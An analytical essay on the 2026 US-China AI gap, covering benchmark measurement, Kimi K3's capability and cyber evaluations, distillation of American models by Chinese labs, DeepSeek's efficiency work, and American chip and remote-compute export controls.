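Press reports in 2026 mostly gave the gap as a percentage, and it looked small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7% in March. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), these were Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0. In February 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 came out, the gap between it and OpenAI's o1 was only 0.4%, so by this measure China fell further behind over the following year.

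Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, also measures the gap as a percentage, and its figure shrank. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, when GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding. The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

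Claude Opus 4.6's 2.7% lead is about 40 points on ratings of around 1,500. Ratings of that size usually come from leaderboards where people vote for the better of two answers, and only the differences between such ratings are meaningful. The percentage depends on where the scale starts: if the leaderboard added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6% even though the gap in points stayed the same.

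Another problem with tests marked out of 100 is that scores bunch together near the top. GPT-5.5 has 12 times V4 Pro's odds of success. With that ratio, the stronger model leads by 42 percentage points on a task the weaker one solves half the time, but it can't lead by more than 5 points on a task the weaker one solves 95% of the time. As a set of tests gets older and models score higher on it, the gap in scores shrinks even if the gap in capability stays the same.

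The speed of the frontier matters as well. Roughly,

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the leader gains per month

Epoch AI finds that the frontier gained 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and 14 points a year afterwards. A gap of 7 points therefore meant a lag of 14 months at the older speed, but means 6 months at the newer one. As a result, China's lag in months can shrink while its gap in points grows, as has happened since 2024. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it was only 3 points behind the best American model, but Epoch AI calculates that China's lag was 14 months, because the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. In July 2026 the best Chinese model was 5 points behind and the lag was 4 to 5 months.

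The lag in months is more useful than the gap in scores for forecasting when China will reach AGI. A business choosing a model may reasonably care more about the gap in scores, because it is buying what the model can do today.

### Kimi K3

That July model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest evidence so far that China had caught up. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These American models were between one and seven weeks old. Kimi K3 also came third in the Artificial Analysis ranking and first in a ranking of models for designing web pages, and it matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips.

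But Moonshot's selection of tests favoured its model. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35 tests, and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. scaling01 estimated the lag on two broader scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, where agents and fairly short coding tasks had 58% of the weight, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. A preliminary score on Epoch's index put it between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3's early results on FrontierMath were below those of the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

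The preliminary estimate held up. By September, Epoch AI had a fuller score for Kimi K3, 157.3 instead of scaling01's 155.5, which still placed it between the same two OpenAI models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 in August. An August update of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 155.2, six points above the April version. DeepSeek made that gain in under four months, while the frontier usually takes about five.

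Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking tests. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. The most powerful attacks achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

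The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

The score of 0 out of 41 exaggerates the difference because it counts only the last step of an attack. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and on that measure Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Counting only the last step can hide steady improvement until a model completes it. But that step matters in practice, since an attack that almost works is of little use to an attacker. Employers may likewise have little use for an agent that almost finishes its work.

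UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. The results still fit a broader pattern of a narrowing gap. UK AISI had earlier put open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese models were also catching up in hacking, though from further behind.

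### The autumn and December releases

In late October, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version. Tests with private questions or answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 45%, and four complex agent tasks make up 55%. Huxiu reports that in a test of autonomous scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, with most open models below 10%. On the new index, Chinese models trailed the best American score by 12 points in October, or about 21%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% that month.

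American companies then released new models in November, which raised the top score from 58 to 65. Chinese companies followed with their own in early December. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42, ten points more than its predecessor, and MiniMax-M4 scored 47, tying Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked just below both. All four scored below OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57.

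The 18-point gap is hard to convert into months because the index is so new. American models gained 7 points in about six weeks. If they had kept up that pace all year, 18 points would equal a lag of about three and a half months. Their pace before November was probably slower, which would make the lag longer.

Six weeks is also too short a period to settle whether the lag is growing. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops all at once, so a measurement taken just after a burst of American releases will look bad for China. December is more worrying for the Chinese companies because two of them did release new flagship models, yet the best Chinese score rose by only one point.

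Chinese models used to make up for being weaker by being cheaper. In April, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven tests. By December, Huxiu put GLM-5.4 at $5.08 per task, about five times the $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, a much stronger model. GLM-5.4 may be unusually expensive for a Chinese model, but a fast follower is supposed to cost less than the leader.

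### Which way the measurements are biased

Most of the known biases make the lag look shorter than it is. The best known is tuning, in which a developer trains its model for the public tests used to judge it. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch AI thinks their developers tune more aggressively. V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it is nearly level on public science and mathematics questions but far behind on PortBench.

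Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese models also do badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, which are both public. Like PortBench, these tests require a model to work through a long task by itself. A real weakness in long tasks would produce much the same scores as tuning. So would distillation, if a model picks up an American model's answers more easily than its ability to keep working on a task. In China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, also named demanding reasoning and tool use as weak points of Chinese models. A weakness in long tasks is worse for China's prospects of reaching AGI than tuning would be, because most paid intellectual work consists of long tasks.

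A second possible bias is that the most detailed evaluations come from the US government. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Besides capability, CAISI scores how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. The department might prefer a long lag, as proof that its restrictions work, or a short one, as an argument for tightening them. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because it is private. But CAISI published its formula and most of its scores, and Epoch's ranking of V4 Pro matches CAISI's. I'd trust CAISI's evaluations more than a developer's own choice of tests.

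Foreign testers may also fail to get a Chinese model's best performance, which would make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI had to use a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. A similar setup mistake would be harder to notice in agent tests, where the surrounding software matters more.

American companies also have models that they haven't released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though this may have been an earlier version. The public got Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable, on 9 June. An analyst who counts from the public release therefore misses three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 believes that they spend perhaps a month less on safety testing before release. Unreleased models matter most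 if American companies use them for AI research, because they would then speed up progress at the frontier before outsiders could test them.

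## How followers learn from the leaders' models and research

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Chinese developers matched six American records, each within five to nine months, with far less compute than the American companies had. This was possible partly because the second developer to reach a capability needs less compute than the first. Followers get some of this saving automatically with every American release, but some of it depends on access to American models, which their owners can restrict.

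### Knowing what works

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first chain-of-thought model. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users and gave only an outline of how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. But the release showed every other developer that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in much the same way.

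DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described two methods that the company had tried without success. One scored each step of the reasoning instead of the final result, and the other searched through a tree of possible next steps. Many researchers had thought both were promising, and anyone who read the paper could give them a lower priority. Published successes help followers even more. Almost every language model, Chinese or American, uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

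Papers leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as how to rescue a training run that starts to go wrong after a month. Companies can get this knowledge by hiring people from the leading labs. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. A follower still has to run plenty of its own experiments, as MiniMax and Z.ai do, but with such hires more of them should succeed.

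### The falling compute cost of a fixed capability

A follower also gains simply by arriving later, because methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI and researchers at MIT made the best-known estimate of this effect in 2024. They collected more than 200 results that language models from 2012 to 2023 had achieved on standard tests of predicting text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size, the amount of text it trained on and the year. The effect of the year shows how much less compute a later model needs for the same error. By their estimate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months:

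compute needed after t months = original compute × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, a developer would need an eighth of the original compute.

Suppose a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute. If its compute never grew, better methods would take about 27 months to make up the difference. If its compute also doubled every 8 months, it would match the leader's old model after about 13 months. The measured lag is shorter than 13 months. The follower's disadvantage in training runs may be smaller than a factor of ten, or methods may now improve faster than they did before 2023. The follower may also benefit from distillation or other help that the formula leaves out.

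In a later MIT study, published in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain since 2012 came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Developers of small models had gained much less. A follower with few chips may therefore benefit less from new methods than the average suggests.

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The estimate compares the prices of models with similar test scores, so it also reflects cheaper chips and price competition. Lower running costs help a follower serve customers and produce training data, but the estimate is weak evidence about the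 cost of training.

### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a set of prompts, such as programming problems that the follower's model often gets wrong. The follower sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, perhaps by running each program and keeping those that work, and then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest.

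Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | prompt and answer so far)

If the student model gives the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 at a 90% chance. Over many examples, the student learns to write as the teacher would, including on problems that were not in the training set.

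Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The owner can see the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible token, whereas a customer usually sees only the token the model chose. An outsider therefore learns less from each answer, but can still learn a good deal from a few thousand answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further.

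A model learns more from its teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone. In mathematics, for example, the working shows which steps to try on the next problem and how to check them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba collected the reasoning of two Claude Opus models and used it to train three generations of Qwen.

The teacher can also score answers that the student writes itself, and the developer uses the scores to choose which answers to train on or reward. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained this way could in principle become better than its teacher. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai used Claude to judge its models' outputs and filter training data, and that Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge.

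According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build training environments and research new model designs. This is ordinary research use of a good AI model, not distillation, because nobody trains a model on Claude's answers. It may help a company that is trying to catch up just as much as distillation.

### What a student does not learn

AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It works best for selected skills. The student model must already be capable, and its developer has to pay for most of the training that made it capable.

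Long tasks are probably harder to copy than short ones. A student trained only on the teacher's successful work gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability then compound over many steps. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 0.2% of steps completes a 100-step task 82% of the time, but one with a 1% rate completes it only 37% of the time. A test of short questions would barely separate the two. This would help explain why Chinese models do worse on long tasks than on exams, though a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

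The student may also miss skills that the teacher's owner blocks. The Decoder suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's uneven scores, because Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so its answers would contain few examples to copy. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges barely cover those subjects. General reasoning seems to carry over to other fields. Both could be true if the student gains general ability but lacks practice in the hardest specialised steps.

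The Shanghai researchers who copied o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. That would make a follower much less likely to overtake the leader, though it could still reach AGI after someone else had built it.

### The scale that American companies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first figures on distillation, accusing DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response), according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June it attributed another 28.8 million to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million or more.

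In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These periods partly overlap with those in the earlier disclosures, so adding the two sets of figures would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's figure is striking because the company accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges in the earlier disclosures. In July, DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

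The counts come from Anthropic alone, and they are a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its replies. Most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up data it had already collected. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total about 750 billion tokens, or 2% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025. But a worked solution from a frontier model can teach much more than the same amount of ordinary web text, and Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

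The US government made a stronger accusation that month in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

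Chinese officials had replied in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that they called distillation a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is standard and not in itself illegal. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese government encourages it in documents as a way to make AI cheaper, without telling companies to use American models. The American complaint is about taking outputs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

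### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The US official who described the Chengdu meeting told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The only estimate in months of distillation's effect on the lag comes from Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July he put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. If he is right, distillation has halved the lag. But he gave no method, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports to China and loses business if others copy its models. His figure is therefore best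 read as a high estimate, and even by that estimate China would be well under two years behind without distillation.

The timing is some evidence against distillation as the main reason the gap narrowed. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's reading of the chart. DeepSeek V2 had already come within 3 points in May 2024. The security agencies date the large distillation campaigns from late 2024, after most of the narrowing. Smaller-scale copying may have contributed earlier, and the frontier was moving slowly at the time. Since then the frontier has moved more than twice as fast, and distillation could explain much of how Chinese companies have kept up.

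The advisory doesn't settle the question, because it infers from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development, without comparing models trained with and without it. Some details are also wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. That is possible, but Kimi K3 came out within seven weeks of Fable 5, so Moonshot probably added the data late in training, after it had built most of the model.

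### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 shows how much a Chinese company could save through its own engineering. The compute for a training run is roughly

6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many. V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta deliberately chose a simple design that was less likely to fail during training.

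DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which chips can process about twice as fast. It compressed the model's working memory of the text so far, so that long documents need less memory. It also arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them. This helped because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

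The well-known $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 is 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, and DeepSeek's own report says it also leaves out earlier research and experiments. These omissions are good reasons not to treat the figure as the cost of developing V3, but they don't change the number of operations used to train it. The chip-hours are also plausible, since each chip would have had to run at only about a third of its rated 16-bit speed.

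For R1, DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning that it had published in early 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks which are correct. Each answer then gets a score:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

In DeepSeek's training method, if 4 of a model's 16 answers to a problem are right, each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how well the first was doing, and DeepSeek saved compute by doing without it. The method also doesn't need a stronger model to learn from. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 16% to 71% without any worked examples. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with small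 models.

R1-Zero wasn't wholly independent of American models. It started from V3, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models. But the main technique was DeepSeek's own, and American companies can use it too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

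DeepSeek is part of a wider shift. Jin and colleagues found that after the American chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research moved towards topics like compressing models and running them more cheaply. Chinese developers also copied open AI projects to work on them much more often around major American policy changes, while activity on American projects hardly rose. The timing suggests the controls encouraged this work, although a general boom in open models may explain some of it.

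### The delay of GLM-5.5

By late 2026 American companies had made their models harder to distil. Claude, for instance, now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One of two people who described the delay to reporters attributed it partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a new American rule on overseas computing could push the release into early 2027 or later.

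On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead of GLM-5.5, which is supposed to have about 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion, but Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.4's large gain over its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index shows that Z.ai improved something other than size. But it still trails Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and is expensive to run. The new design may save more memory than computation.

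This is the first good sign that restricting distillation can delay a particular Chinese model, but it comes from one anonymous source, who called the restrictions a partial cause of the delay. Models of this size often run late for ordinary technical reasons. A delay of a few months is also about as consistent with Chhabra's claim that distillation matters a lot as with the view that it is one factor among several.

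Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after safeguards made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models harder to copy and slowed its work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Restrictions by two companies therefore have a limited effect while a third sells a model that is nearly as good. Z.ai had already made a similar switch on a smaller scale. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

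### When leaders keep their best models to themselves

Safeguards against distillation have drawbacks for the companies that use them and for their honest customers. Those customers can't see a model's full reasoning, and the security agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers would harm anyone wrongly suspected. Not releasing a model to the general public is much more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are both restricted in this way.

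A follower can't start to distil a model until it has access to it, so for skills it can only get that way

lag ≥ months the leader holds the model back + months needed to copy it

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got a model as good. If a follower then needed two months to collect the public model's answers, train on them and release the result, it would be at least five and a half months behind Anthropic's own researchers. If American companies held their models back for a year, the gap would grow to at least 14 months, but they would lose a year of sales from their best models, and any one of them could win customers by releasing earlier.

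Followers would still know which goals were reachable, since companies tend to announce impressive results, but they would learn less about how to reach them. OpenAI had already stopped disclosing its leading model's size, hardware and training method by the time it released GPT-4 in 2023. But staff who change jobs would take some of this knowledge with them.

Chinese companies can also learn from one another. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish model weights and research papers, so an improvement at one can reach the others within months without American permission. But this only spreads ideas that at least one of the companies has already had. It also depends on companies continuing to publish, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

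R1 is the best evidence that a follower can reproduce a method its inventor has hidden. But the method's central idea was simple, and a computer could check the answers to mathematics problems. A method that depends on thousands of carefully made training tasks, or on an unreleased model doing much of the research, would be far harder for outsiders to work out.

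## Foreign chips that China buys, rents or refuses

A developer that can't copy a method has to find it through experiments, and experiments need chips. The best AI chips are Nvidia's. The US government has tried to keep them from Chinese companies since 2022, but its restrictions have had many gaps. The Chinese government has also turned down some chips that the US was willing to let China buy.

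### Four years of American controls

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. These were its main steps:

| Date | What the measure covers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast chips such as Nvidia's A100, and equipment and software for making advanced chips |
| November 2023 | Slightly weakened chips such as the A800 and H800, and sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches |
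| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside an AI chip) and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI chips worldwide and some model weights, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China (Washington relented in July) |
| January 2026 | A relaxation that lets Nvidia apply to sell China the much stronger H200 |
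| November 2026 | Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chip sales to five more countries |

Controls on chips hurt AI developers directly, while controls on equipment make it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes. The 2022 rules included both kinds of control, and the chips they blocked were those that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, as *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips* describes. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar restrictions.

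Nvidia responded with chips just inside the limits, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. BIS changed the thresholds in 2023 to cover these chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies based in China wherever they received the chips, to stop them from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

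A Chinese company could still legally use thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia if it rented them from someone else. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), but the Trump administration dropped the rule after four months.

### The rule on rented computing

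The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know that it will supply a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. Those that already had such customers got until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

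Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, a small data centre by 2026 standards. The H800 has the same TPP. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on about 2,000 H800s, so 760 of them would need about five months to repeat the run. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can run experiments and serve some customers, but it could hardly train a frontier model.

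The limit counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A company might still rent several unconnected sites. That would work for serving customers but not for a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. BIS considers these countries likely to let chips leak to China. A third part of the rule gives chipmakers such as TSMC fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a customer in a restricted country is not a restricted AI chip. This will make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

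Some gaps remain. The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, but the same chips could train a language model and the data centre's owner might not notice. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain.

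### How American chips have reached Chinese companies

Some companies bought chips before the controls began. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had about 10,000 A100s by then. These chips helped Chinese developers get started, but they matter less every year, because an A100 has about a third of an H100's processing speed and the H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip.

Export-grade chips came next, in much larger numbers. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024. The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, so it is good for running models but poor for training them. For training, a million H20s are equivalent to about 150,000 H100s.

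*Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* (Techzine) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and others moved more of their training to rented computing in Southeast Asia after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented computing makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. Two-thirds of the rented computing is in Southeast Asia.

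The rented share could be higher. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity would add more than 60% to the computing that China owns. Rented computing would then make up about 38% of the combined total, compared with 23% in the other estimate. King's figure is hypothetical because cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese companies rent.

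Illegal imports are the hardest to measure. Nanos and colleagues say their data shows that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. If most were at least as good as an H100, smuggling has brought China several times as much training capacity as the H20s it bought in 2024.

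Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a gap appears when Taiwanese servers reach China through a third country. The same trade category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that they contained AI chips.

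Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest may have arrived earlier or by other routes, but the evidence for it is in data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The trade figures make large-scale smuggling very likely, but the 1.5-gigawatt total is one firm's estimate.

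Licensed sales have brought China very few of Nvidia's stronger chips, though they should have been the simplest way to get them. By 2026, Beijing was at least as responsible for the shortfall as Washington.

### The H20 and the H200

After the US banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion. The US government reversed the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. By then the Chinese government had turned against the chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

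In December 2025 President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing speed and can train large models. BIS put the offer into effect on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS previously refused such sales by default. It now considers applications case by case if the seller certifies that American customers have enough chips, has the chips tested in the United States, and checks who will use them.

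That week, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been telling agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. Later in January it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. Beijing was evidently rationing the chip rather than banning it, but the approvals did not lead to a steady trade. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia may have left out sales it considers uncertain, so a few chips may still get through. But it expects revenue of $130 billion that quarter without them, so it can do without Chinese sales for now.

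### Less computing now, a home market for Huawei

Officials who favour selling the H200 to China argue that the sales keep the country dependent on Nvidia and take customers from Huawei. The Chinese government seems to expect the same effect, which gives it a good reason to refuse the chips.

Chinese AI companies would find it hard to replace Nvidia's H200 with domestic chips. Garcia Herrero writes that the Huawei and Cambricon chips available to them perform 55% to 75% below the H100. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so replacing 100,000 H200s would take roughly 220,000 to 400,000 Chinese chips. Chinese factories would have to make these on top of their current output, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, also uses its limited capacity to make phone and car chips.

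In return, domestic chipmakers get customers who can't go elsewhere. Their orders fund research, give the chipmakers practice in manufacturing, and give programmers a reason to learn the chipmakers' software. Nvidia has a big advantage in software because AI developers have written code for its chips for well over a decade. When a company like Meituan trains a large model without Nvidia, its engineers find faults in the Chinese software, so the next company may not have to deal with them.

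Renting chips abroad let Beijing avoid much of this trade-off. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reports that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The ban reserved part of the home market for Chinese chips, while Alibaba and ByteDance could still train on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and bring the finished models home. If BIS now refuses most licences for rented computing, Beijing will have to choose between accepting more H200s and leaving its AI companies with less computing power.

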